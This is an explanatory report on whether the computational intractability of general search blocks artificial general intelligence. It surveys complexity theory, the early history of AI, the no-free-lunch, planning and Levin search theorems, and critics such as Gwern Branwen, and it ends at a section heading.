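# Is general search too hard for artificial general intelligence? The intractability argument and its critics

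## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, from planning a delivery round to drafting a contract or proving a theorem. Researchers do not agree on a definition. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) compared several and settled on defining AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. A far stronger notion, universal intelligence, means performing well on every possible problem or in every possible environment, including those no person could handle.

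One long-standing objection to AGI is that it would take too much computation. A machine that knows nothing about a problem can only try out possible solutions, and there are soon too many for any computer to check. Knowledge of a particular field reduces the number, but what helps in chess does not help in chemistry. On this view, the builders of a general intelligence have to work through the fields one at a time, and the hardest field delays the whole project. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute that it supports forecasts about machines.

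### Search and its cost

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described problem solving in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They said that stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test, and search is the process of generating and testing candidates until one does.

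Suppose a driver wants to cross a city where ten streets lead out of every junction. Each junction is a state, and driving down one street to the next junction is a move. The branching factor is the number of moves open at each state, here ten, and the depth is the number of moves in a complete route. A program that can recognise the destination but has no other information has 10 routes of one move to try, 100 of two moves, and in general bᵈ routes for branching factor b and depth d.

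With ten choices at each move, a search 20 moves deep has 10²⁰ possible routes. A computer that checks 10¹⁸ routes a second would finish in 100 seconds. At depth 30 there are 10³⁰ routes, and the same computer would need 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. AI researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. A computer a thousand times faster would search only three moves deeper in the same time.

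The numbers for real games are worse. In 1960, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, estimated that the paths through checkers involve some 10⁴⁰ move choices and those through chess some 10¹²⁰. Even a parallel computer made of every particle in the galaxy, he wrote, would take impossibly long to finish the chess calculation. He concluded that hardware alone would not make blind search practical. Bennett notes that any problem can in theory be framed as search, so the difficulty is not limited to games and maps. In a proof, for example, the state is the list of lines written so far and a move is the next inference.

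Yet navigation software finds a route across a city in a fraction of a second. Suppose the city has 100,000 junctions and a million one-way stretches of street. If two partial routes arrive at the same junction, the program can discard the longer one, because the remaining options are the same for both. It stores only the shortest route found so far to each junction and checks each stretch of street about once, so it takes about a million steps instead of 10³⁰. This is constrained search, which uses known structure in the problem to rule out most candidates without testing them. General search uses no knowledge of the problem beyond a way to test candidates.

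If the driver must instead visit 30 customers and return home by the shortest route, the program can no longer safely discard the longer of two partial routes, because that one may have visited more customers. It can compare two routes only if they have visited the same set of customers. There are 2³⁰ such sets, about a billion, and the number doubles with each added customer. This is called the travelling salesman problem. Computer scientists have some very good methods for it, but they differ from the one that finds the way across town.

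Knowledge can also shrink the branching factor. Newell and Simon illustrated this with an equation from school algebra, AX + B = CX + D. A naive generator would guess numbers for X and test each one. A better generator compares the equation with the form of a solution, finds a CX term that doesn't belong on the right, and subtracts it from both sides. It then removes B from the left in the same way and divides. It has only one option at each step, so the branching factor is one and the search doesn't explode. They also cited chess, where programs of the day sometimes grew trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. They concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence.

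They also explained what makes such savings possible. If solutions lie at random among the candidates, no system can do better than any other except by luck, as the no free lunch theorem later made precise. Intelligent search needs some pattern in where the solutions lie, and the searcher must be able to detect that pattern and adjust which candidates it generates.

### How computer scientists grade difficulty

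Complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, usually written n. Growth like n² or n³ is polynomial. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow faster than any polynomial, as 2ⁿ does. At n = 100, n³ is one million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Four classes of problem recur in the debate over AGI.

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. "Is there a route across town shorter than ten kilometres?" belongs here.
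- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round of these customers shorter than 100 kilometres?" belongs here: finding the round may be hard, but anyone who has one can add up its length. Every problem in P is also in NP.
- **NP-hard** problems are at least as hard as everything in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard.
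- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and also many problems of planning and of play against an opponent, where a winning strategy may be far too long to write down.

These labels normally describe the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of a given size, which may be nothing like a typical one. Concluding that a problem is intractable because it is NP-hard also assumes that P and NP differ, which nearly all specialists expect but nobody has proved.

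Some problems are harder still, because no algorithm can solve them, however much time and memory it has. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it can be proved from the axioms that mathematicians ordinarily use. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, built on this result a careful modern version of the claim that general search is too hard. They argued that discovering proofs involves unbounded search, so settling open questions will stay difficult for computers for the same reason that it is difficult for people. They then considered three apparent counterexamples, in which AI methods had settled or advanced open questions, and replied that all three were brute-force search on logically simple statements. Three results, the latest published in 2024, are weak evidence about what later systems can do. The argument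 from logic does not depend on them, but it applies equally to human mathematicians, who settle open questions all the time, so it gives no reason to think that machines will fall short of people.

### The argument in six steps

With these terms in hand, the objection to AGI runs as follows.

1. General search is intractable.
2. Search becomes feasible only by using the structure of a domain, that is, of a family of problems with shared structure, such as route planning, protein folding or contract law.
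3. That structure differs from domain to domain, and what makes one domain tractable does not carry over to the next.
4. AGI needs competence in many domains.
5. Each domain therefore needs separate work.
6. The slowest domain therefore sets the pace for AGI.

This report calls the claim in step 3 inhomogeneity. The driver's two errands are a small example. The city and the car are the same, but the method that makes the first errand easy fails on the second.

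In step 1, "general" covers any problem at all, which is the scope of universal intelligence, but in step 4 it covers only the work that people do. People do this work with brains of limited size and speed, so they cannot be searching blindly either. If the argument stopped after step 1, the obvious reply would be that AGI does not need general search any more than people do. Steps 2 and 3 are needed to block that reply by claiming that the alternative to blind search comes in separate pieces.

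Most of the disagreement is about the move to step 5, which could be false even if steps 1 to 4 are all true. If structure does differ between domains, the amount of separate work depends heavily on who or what has to find that structure. If programmers must discover it and write it into the machine by hand, "separate work" means a research project for contract law, another for protein folding, and so on for a very long list of domains. If a single learning method can pick up the structure of each domain from examples, separate work may mean little more than separate data for each one. It may mean even less where learning in one domain improves performance in another, which researchers call transfer.

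Step 6 depends on how people organise the work. Suppose the domains need T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₙ years. If separate teams work on all the domains at once, AGI arrives after the largest of these times, so the hardest domain is the rate-limiting factor. If one team takes the domains in turn, AGI arrives after the sum of the times. Both calculations assume that AGI requires every domain. Someone who would accept a system with a few gaps can leave out the slowest domains, which may bring the date much closer.

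### Three conclusions that need separating

People draw at least three different conclusions from this chain of reasoning, often in the same breath.

One conclusion is that AGI is impossible. This is the boldest conclusion and the one the six steps support least. Even if every step holds, building AGI would take a long but finite programme of work. Showing that it is impossible would require at least one necessary domain that no feasible machine can ever master, and an explanation of how human brains master it.

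Another claim is that AGI will come late. This is the claim that steps 5 and 6 support, if they hold. But a theorem about how the required computation grows with n does not give the year in which engineers will have handled contract law well enough. A related post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, argues for a significant probability that creating an AGI from scratch is itself an intractable problem, which human evolution solved only by luck that observers like us were bound to find in their past. That argument could succeed even if all domains shared one structure, because it concerns how hard it is to find the right program, whatever the program then does.

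The remaining conclusion is that AI will improve slowly once AGI exists, when AI systems might do the research that improves AI systems. If progress depends on deeper and deeper search with a branching factor of ten, each additional move of depth requires ten times the computing power, and a self-improving system soon runs out of computers. This conclusion bears on the fear or hope of a sudden leap to vastly superhuman intelligence, but not on whether AGI arrives in five years or fifty. A person can consistently expect AGI soon and slow improvement afterwards, or AGI late and fast improvement.

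### Where the parts come from

The combined argument doesn't seem to come from any single text. Its parts are old, though, and most come from people who ran into trouble while trying to build general systems.

The best-known attempt was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon developed from 1957 with the programmer J. C. Shaw. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the program. The textbook chapter O'Reilly's *GPS* gives the aim as "a single computer program that could solve any problem", given a suitable description of it. GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for a move that reduces that kind of difference. If it could not yet make the move, it set a subgoal of reaching a state where it could. The same procedure worked for logic exercises and puzzles.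 But for each new kind of problem, a person had to describe the states, the moves, and which moves reduced which differences, so the description already contained much of the domain's structure.

In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem (quoted in Dean and Naibo). A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

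By the early 1970s the shortfall was plain enough that the Science Research Council, which funded research in Britain, asked an outsider to assess the field. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey forms the first part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, which was that researchers had failed to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He found that it had cancelled out every advantage faster computers brought to programs for proving theorems from axioms, and that general problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems. The programs that worked relied on a large quantity of detailed knowledge about the problem domain, built in by their designers.

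Lighthill's account comes closer to the full argument than anything else from the period. He described the combinatorial explosion and the need for domain structure, and he expected the field to split over the following twenty-five years into specialities, each tied to its own area of application. He saw no general machine on the way, so he did not say that the slowest speciality would determine when one arrived. He reported that most students of the field thought highly general systems that could learn over a large body of knowledge were an unrealistic hope for the twentieth century.

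His forecasts about particular domains test this style of reasoning, with mixed results. He correctly predicted that no general system would arrive before 2000. But he thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, and that the combinatorial explosion would limit machines to learning to recognise spoken words from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Learned systems now routinely recognise both handwriting and speech. In the case of speech, he mistook a true statement about the number of combinations for a limit on what a learning machine could do.

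Lighthill cited DENDRAL as an example of success through detailed domain knowledge. The program works out a molecule's structure from mass-spectrometer data, which gives the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. Many structures fit a given chemical formula, so DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge of how structures relate to spectra to discard most of them and rank the rest by plausibility. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who led the project with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, concluded from it during the 1970s that the power of such a program comes mainly from knowledge of its domain and only to a small degree from its method of reasoning. The expert systems that followed supported his conclusion, but knowledge engineers had to work with new specialists for every new field. This is probably the historical model for step 5, if it has one.

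Newell reached a similar conclusion by considering methods. In 1969 he described a trade-off between a method's generality and its power. A method that assumes little about its problems applies to many of them but guarantees little on each. Adding assumptions makes it more powerful but applicable to fewer problems. The Turing lecture expresses the same idea as a contrast between "weak" and "strong" methods. Means-ends analysis is a weak method, used when a system knows too little to avoid search. Newell and Simon placed linear programming at the strong end. It is a standard way to find the best mix of quantities under fixed limits, and its calculation may be long but never branches. They admitted that selective generators usually postpone the explosion and seldom prevent it.

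The trade-off is hard to dispute for any one method with fixed assumptions, but it is less obviously true of a system that has many strong methods or acquires new ones. Minsky had already expected an intelligent machine to need a variety of mechanisms and a way to recognise the kind of problem it faced, so that it could choose a method. Newell himself did not treat the trade-off as a reason to give up on generality. According to the National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), he spent the decades after GPS identifying the limitations that kept such programs from growing into a general theory of the mind, and working to overcome them. In his last decade he did this through Soar, a single architecture meant to cover all of cognition.

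John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known of the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill had used the word to mean stored human experience with one type of problem. The difference matters because if every heuristic is human expertise about one domain, step 5 follows almost by definition. McCarthy held that some heuristics are specific to an application and others are general. He conceded that the inventors of GPS and of later general schemes had promised too much, but he still thought it most likely that one such scheme would eventually prove adequate.

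The argument reappeared in the 2000s, without reference to its history, among people trying to build AGI. In April 2008 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel remarked on an AGI mailing list that truly general AI is possible only with infinite processing power. Another participant replied that this was trivial, and that the real difficulty was that any useful intelligence must give up some generality to avoid exponential growth in computation. His example was a learning agent that has to work out which of its past actions led to the present outcome. If every pixel and every past moment might matter, the number of situations to tell apart grows very quickly. With 100 black-or-white pixels and a memory of ten moments, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰¹. He thought describing the scene in words would not solve the problem, since even a full description of an ordinary kitchen, down to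 the fly on the window, would take pages.

He proposed building assumptions about the world into the agent from the start. He also anticipated the reply that a machine could learn better assumptions for itself. He argued that learning to learn must eventually rely on a procedure that the machine did not learn, and that if this procedure is too general, the exponential growth returns.

The post covers the first two steps of the argument very well but goes no further. It says that strong assumptions about the world are needed, but it doesn't show that these must differ from one domain to the next. The same assumptions might serve an agent in kitchens, laboratories and law offices, for example that objects persist, that causes come before effects, and that most things far away do not matter to the task at hand. So a reader could accept everything in the post and still expect one general design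 to work.

In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a participant on what appears to be the same list questioned how much the exponential matters. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universally intelligent agent, and the computation needed to run anything like it directly grows exponentially. The participant estimated that the exponent could be small enough in practice to put at least human-level AGI within reach of ordinary silicon, though the computation required would climb steeply soon after. The arithmetic allows for this. If the number of steps grows as 2 to the power 0.02n, a problem of size 1,000 takes about a million steps, which is trivial for a computer, and a problem of size 5,000 takes about 10³⁰. Where human-level performance falls on such a curve is an empirical question.

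## What has been proved about the difficulty of general search?

Several theorems bear on the first step of the argument, the claim that general search is intractable. They differ in how much information the search program has. In some, it can only test candidates, while in others it has a complete description of the problem and still has no fast method.

### Search without any knowledge of the problem

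The best known of these results is the no free lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered programs that look for a good point in a finite set X. A function f, hidden from the program, gives each point a value from another finite set. The program picks a point, learns its value, and uses everything it has learned so far to choose the next point. Let d be the series of values it has seen after m different points. For any two search methods a and b, Wolpert and Macready proved that

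Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over every possible function f. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for both methods. A method that moves towards better values does no better, on average over all functions, than one that moves away from them or picks points at random.

An example with three points shows why. Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each point and the program is searching for a 1. There are eight such functions, and seven of them contain a 1. Whichever point the program tries first, four of the seven have a 1 there. Two more have a 1 at the second point it tries, and the remaining one has its only 1 at the third. The program therefore needs 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11 evaluations over the seven functions, an average of 11/7, or about 1.57, whatever order it searches in. Choosing the next point based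 on earlier results doesn't help, because a 0 at one point is no evidence about the other two.

If the programmer knows that the values never decrease from left to right, only 001, 011 and 111 remain. Searching from the right then always takes one evaluation, compared with an average of two from the left.

| Function | Evaluations from the left | Evaluations from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
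| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Starting from the right saves three evaluations on the non-decreasing functions and loses exactly three on the other four.

The theorem shows that all methods are equal, but it doesn't show that search is hard. With a million points instead of three, the average over all functions that contain a 1 is still just under two evaluations, because about half the values of a typical function are 1s. Search becomes hard when solutions are rare. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, if n of the |X| points are solutions and could be anywhere, any method that never evaluates the same point twice needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations. If just one of the driver's 10³⁰ routes is acceptable, that comes to about 5 × 10²⁹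 evaluations. Step 1 of the argument depends more on this formula than on the no free lunch theorem.

Both results assume that the program cannot inspect the problem it is solving. They count evaluations of new points, not running time. Wolpert and Macready also exclude branch and bound, a standard technique that discards whole groups of candidates by evaluating partial solutions. The driver's navigation software compares the lengths of partial routes, so the theorem does not cover it either. The restriction to finite sets matters less, since every digital computer satisfies it. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems hold outside a few extreme cases.

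The result also depends on which functions are averaged. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem, for sets of equally likely functions. All methods perform equally on such a set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the points of any function in the set gives another function in the set. The set of non-decreasing functions is not closed, because it includes the function with values 0, 0, 1 but not the one with values 1, 0, 0. With three points and two possible values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed. With ten points and two values, 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ are. Limiting a set to functions whose neighbouring values differ by no more than some amount, or that have no more than some number of local minima, also prevents it from being closed, provided the limit excludes at least one function.

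Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorem matters even though hardly anyone believes that all functions are equally likely, because the uniform average was only ever a mathematical tool. Performance depends on how well a method fits the distribution of problems it is used on. Knowing that this distribution is not uniform is not enough to choose a method, because a method that does better under some distributions does correspondingly worse under the others. The choice also requires a roughly correct assumption about which problems are likely.

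This is good support for step 2 of the argument, that feasible search needs structure, but not for step 3, that the structure differs from domain to domain. The assumption that values never decrease could hold for problems from many fields, and a single search order would then work for all of them.

Wolpert's version of the theorem for supervised learning, where a program generalises from labelled examples, shows that a machine needs an assumption even to learn the right assumptions from data. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same collection of learning methods. One always chooses the method that has best predicted data held back from training, and the other always chooses the worst. They do equally well on new cases when their results are averaged over all possible target functions. Nobody works like the second scientist, so researchers evidently share some assumption about the world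 that favours the first, though he says nobody has formalised it. Scientists in every field rely on this assumption, so at least one useful inductive bias (an assumption by which a learner prefers some solutions to others that fit the data equally well) is not specific to a domain.

### Planning with a complete description

A planner usually has a description of what each action does, which it might use to avoid blind search. The classic language for such descriptions is STRIPS, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program from 1971. A STRIPS problem consists of a list of conditions that can be true or false, a starting state, a set of goals, and operators that change the conditions. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, to move block C from block A to the table, C must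 be on A and have nothing on top of it. Afterwards, C is on the table and A has nothing on top of it. Describing a problem with three blocks and a table takes 12 conditions and 18 operators.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. This means that the decision problem is in PSPACE and that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time.

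Membership in PSPACE is not obvious, because n conditions allow 2ⁿ states and the shortest plan may be exponentially long. Bylander's algorithm avoids writing the plan down. It looks for a state that splits the plan into two halves, one from the start to that state and one from there to the goal, then splits each half the same way. This recursion is only about n levels deep, so the algorithm needs little memory, although it may take exponential time.

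He showed that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE by encoding computers as planning problems. One condition records which symbol is in a given memory cell, another records the machine's internal state and position, and three operators together reproduce one step of the computation. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A fast planner for all STRIPS problems could therefore be used to quickly solve any problem that can be solved in polynomial memory.

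Planning remains hard even with very simple operators. Bylander showed that it stays PSPACE-complete when each operator has two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work extended this result to two preconditions and one effect. With one precondition and one effect, the problem is NP-hard, but whether it is in NP is still unknown. The answer depends largely on whether the shortest plans in this case can be exponentially long. Edelkamp and colleagues showed by computer that with six conditions, which allow 64 states, the shortest plan never takes more than 39 actions.

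Bylander's theorem applies to planners of any design, including learned ones, that must answer every instance correctly. It is a worst-case result, so it does not measure how often planners meet hard instances in practice. Bylander used it as a constraint on theories of intelligence. He argued that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computation, and that a theory requiring it therefore cannot explain intelligence. He looked for kinds of planning that are always easy and found three.

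- If every operator has only positive preconditions (conditions that must be true, never false) and changes one condition, planning takes polynomial time. A slightly modified blocks world belongs here, since the planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers it wants.
- If every operator has at most one precondition and the number of goals is limited, the planner can search a much smaller space exhaustively.
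- If operators have no preconditions, the planner can work backwards from the goals by means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver.

These cases seemed to Bylander to need quite different algorithms and data structures, which is some evidence for step 3, even within a single formal language. Small changes to the question also affect the difficulty. For example, finding the *shortest* plan in the blocks world is NP-hard. Bylander still saw a role for general planners. He expected researchers to find many special-purpose techniques and encode them in a general-purpose planner, much as programmers write many algorithms in one programming language.

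### Storing the answers in advance

A machine might work out the right response to every situation beforehand, so that it doesn't have to search when it acts. Several researchers proposed this for robots in the 1980s. *Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) argued that the table of responses must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain.

He considered a robot with n yes-or-no sensors. If every combination of readings can occur, the robot faces 2ⁿ situations. A plan that only decides whether to act or wait gives one of two answers in each situation, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. In a circuit of g logic gates, each gate can be one of 16 types, and each of its two inputs can connect to one of g + n places. There are therefore at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ circuits for the act-or-wait decision. For every plan to have a circuit, g must grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ.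 With 100 sensors, most plans need more than 10²⁷ gates.

Like the no free lunch theorem, this result covers all possible functions, most of which have no pattern. A plan with a strong pattern may fit in a small circuit. Ginsberg accepted this, but he doubted that real robots need only plans of that kind and challenged his opponents to show it. Nine blocks that should spell "fruitcake" can stand in more than 362,880 arrangements, and in chess, moving one piece by a square can change the best move.

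He also noticed that the same count seems to rule out planning, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. He answered that people manage to figure out what to do in a predictable environment, and that a program might do the same. This answer weakens his case against stored reactions. If the world is regular enough for a compact planner, it may also be regular enough for a compact set of reactions, and counting circuits can't show which of them is possible. He concluded that it is impractical to prepare for every situation, but he would not say the same about preparing for all the reasonably likely ones.

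### General methods with a guarantee

There are also positive results, which get less attention in this debate. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a general method, now called Levin search, for any problem where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. As *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains, the method runs all possible programs side by side, giving each l-bit program a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. It checks the answers they produce and stops at the first correct one. If some l-bit program solves the problem in time t, including the check, Levin search solves it in time at most 2ˡt, and nobody has to know in advance which program that is. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the same bound.

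The factor 2ˡ stays the same as the problem grows. Complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors, and by that standard Levin search is as fast as the best program. If P equals NP, Levin search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist.

The problem with Levin search is its constant factor, which for a program of 100 bits, about 13 characters of text, is 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. Suppose a program of that length solves problems of size n in n² steps, while blind enumeration has to try 2ⁿ candidates. Levin search overtakes enumeration at around n = 114, when both need more than 10³⁴ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about half a billion years to perform that many.

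Search time therefore still includes an exponential factor, but that factor depends on the length of the unknown program, not on the size of the problem. If the builders can supply all but 20 bits of the program, the factor falls to about a million. The knowledge they supply need not concern a particular domain. A programming language in which useful procedures are short would reduce search time in many domains. Hutter notes that researchers have applied Levin search successfully when they used it carefully.

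His own algorithm also covers problems with no quick check, provided they are well defined. It spends a tenth of its time listing mathematical proofs, looking for ones which establish that some program p solves the problem within some time bound. Another tenth goes to calculating those bounds for the input x, and the remaining 80 per cent to running whichever program has the lowest bound so far. The total time is at most

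5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time bound for p, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that bound, and d and c do not depend on x. For large inputs this can come very close to being only five times slower than the fastest program with a proof. But c doubles with every additional bit in the length of the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits it exceeds 10³⁰⁰. Hutter concedes that his constants are tremendous and that for poorly specified problems the theorem does not help at all. Drafting a contract is such a problem, and so is a good deal of other human work.

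Hutter applied similar reasoning to agents. AIXItl is a version of AIXI, his model of a universally intelligent agent, with limits on time and size that make it computable. It outperforms any other agent limited to time t and size l, and its computing time is on the order of t·2ˡ. For l = 100, the factor 2ˡ is again about 10³⁰.

Together these results rule out one reading of step 1, that no general method can exist. General methods exist that are close to the best possible in the long run, but they require too much computation for a machine that starts with no knowledge.

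### How complex must a general predictor be?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg studied the size of a general system rather than its speed. He considered programs that predict each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

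Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated the beginning. But no predictor learns every sequence that a computer can generate. For any predictor, a second program can run it and always print the opposite of its prediction, producing a sequence on which the predictor is wrong at every step.

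The second program is the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn *all* sequences up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more, which rules out a short formula when n is large.

This is a limit on universal intelligence, a standard that people don't meet either. For example, the binary digits of π from the millionth place onwards look like coin tosses to almost anyone, though a fairly short program can print them. The bound also doesn't specify where the complexity comes from. Programmers could write it in by hand, one domain after another, as step 5 requires, but a short learning program could also acquire it from a large body of data. The trained system would then be complex even though its designers had written very little.

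### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, compare machines directly with people, which the other results do not do. They consider systems that may answer a question or abstain. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It is trusted by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

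The proof adapts Gödel's and Turing's work on the limits of logic and computation. In the simplest version, a program G sends its own code to the AI system A, with the question of whether G always halts. If A answers yes, G runs forever. If A gives any other reply, G stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer yes, because G would then run forever and the answer would be false. So G stops, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but A can never give the correct answer.

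Panigrahy and Sharan construct a planning problem in which each configuration of a running program is a state, each step is a move, and halting is the goal. It follows that every accurate, trusted, deterministic system outputs "don't know" on some planning problem that has no solution, even though there is a short proof that it has none.

They also consider graph reachability, the question of whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. Here runs are limited to T steps instead of being unlimited. For any T, there is a network of size T that an accurate system cannot settle unless it runs for nearly T steps, even though a proof of constant length shows that the target is unreachable. A short program describes the network, and a number like 10³⁰ takes only about 100 bits to write, so the required time can be exponential in the length of the description.

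The comparison with people depends on what "trusted" means. Here it means that A is assumed to be accurate, and that assumption may rest on proofs, on testing or on a mistake. The human proof uses the assumption as a premise, so a person who doesn't make it cannot complete the proof. A second AI system that made the same assumption about A could solve the problem as easily as a person can. People also get stuck on questions about themselves. Nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?", though a bystander may know that the person asked will stay silent.

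The definition of human-level reasoning is also strict, since a system that misses one instance does not qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that they are not claiming human reasoning is strictly superior. They add, more speculatively, that questions which refer to the system itself may become plausible once systems have general-purpose abilities. Even then, the theorem would not show that such a system could not plan a delivery round or prove an ordinary theorem.

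### Which results depend on unproved conjectures?

Most of these results are unconditional. The no free lunch theorem, the formula for average search time, Ginsberg's count, the guarantees for Levin search and Hutter's algorithms, Legg's bound and the theorem about accurate, trusted systems would all still hold if P equaled NP. But the negative results hold only under narrow or unusual conditions. They assume that the program can't see the problem, average over functions that mostly have no pattern, require success on every computable sequence up to some complexity, or use a question built around the system that has to answer it.

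Bylander proved that STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for it only if P ≠ PSPACE, which, as he pointed out, nobody has proved. Assuming P ≠ PSPACE is safer than assuming P ≠ NP. Because PSPACE contains NP, P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PSPACE, but P could equal NP and still be smaller than PSPACE.

The travelling salesman problem, shortest plans in the blocks world, and STRIPS with one precondition and one effect are NP-hard, so the usual case for calling them intractable relies on P ≠ NP. The Ingenia theorem, which is about learning human-like behaviour from data, relies on a related conjecture. A proof of P ≠ NP would show that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of the NP-hard planning and routing problems, but those instances might never arise in practical tasks such as planning a delivery route.

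## Do the proofs apply to the problems that intelligent systems face?

Logistics companies plan delivery routes every day, although finding the shortest route is NP-hard. Critics of the intractability argument take such successes as a sign that the theorems, while true, have little bearing on the work an AGI would do. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes this case at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

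### The complexity argument in eight steps

Branwen first wrote out the argument he wanted to attack, filling in steps that its defenders had left unstated. He drew on Ramez Naam, who argued that the difficulty of designing better minds would prevent runaway self-improvement, and on Nathan Myhrvold, who wrote that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. His reconstruction is roughly as follows.

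1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in difficult complexity classes. Examples are the travelling salesman problem, theorem proving and Go.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem earns only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
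6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has small effects, all AIs together have small effects.
8. Intelligent machines will therefore change little.

This argument's conclusion is about what happens after AGI arrives, not when it arrives. But its opening premises rely on the same reading of the theorems as step 1 of the argument against AGI, so an objection to that reading counts against both. Branwen considers this argument valid but thinks each of its first five premises is questionable or false.

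Myhrvold's examples of successful AI were chess and Go. Branwen points out that these games are computationally hard in the same way that was supposed to put mathematics out of AI's reach. Programs beat the best human players at both without having solved either game.

### Ways around a hard problem

Branwen's objection to premise 1 is that the proofs generally concern methods that work on every instance, never use chance, and always return the best answer, even in the worst case. An agent can usually do without some of these properties.

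An intelligent system may only need to do well on typical instances of a problem. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, never needs many more than n log n steps to sort n items, or about 20 million steps for a million items. Quicksort is usually faster in practice, even though it can need n² steps on an unlucky list, or a trillion for a million items.

A system can also accept a tiny risk of error. A common randomised test for prime numbers fails to detect a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that twenty independent runs all fail is less than one in a trillion. Branwen notes that a few repetitions can make an error less likely than a hardware fault caused by cosmic rays.

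The agent can also change the problem. A self-driving car may see less well than a human driver, but it can carry laser sensors that measure distances directly. A warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robots can always determine their location.

Branwen also recommends specialised methods. For example, sorting n arbitrary objects by comparing them takes about n log n steps, but specialised methods can sort numbers and short strings in time roughly proportional to n. This is a good reply to premise 1, but a defender of the argument against AGI can welcome it, because it agrees with step 2 of that argument, which is that feasible methods use the structure of a domain.

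### What the travelling salesman records show

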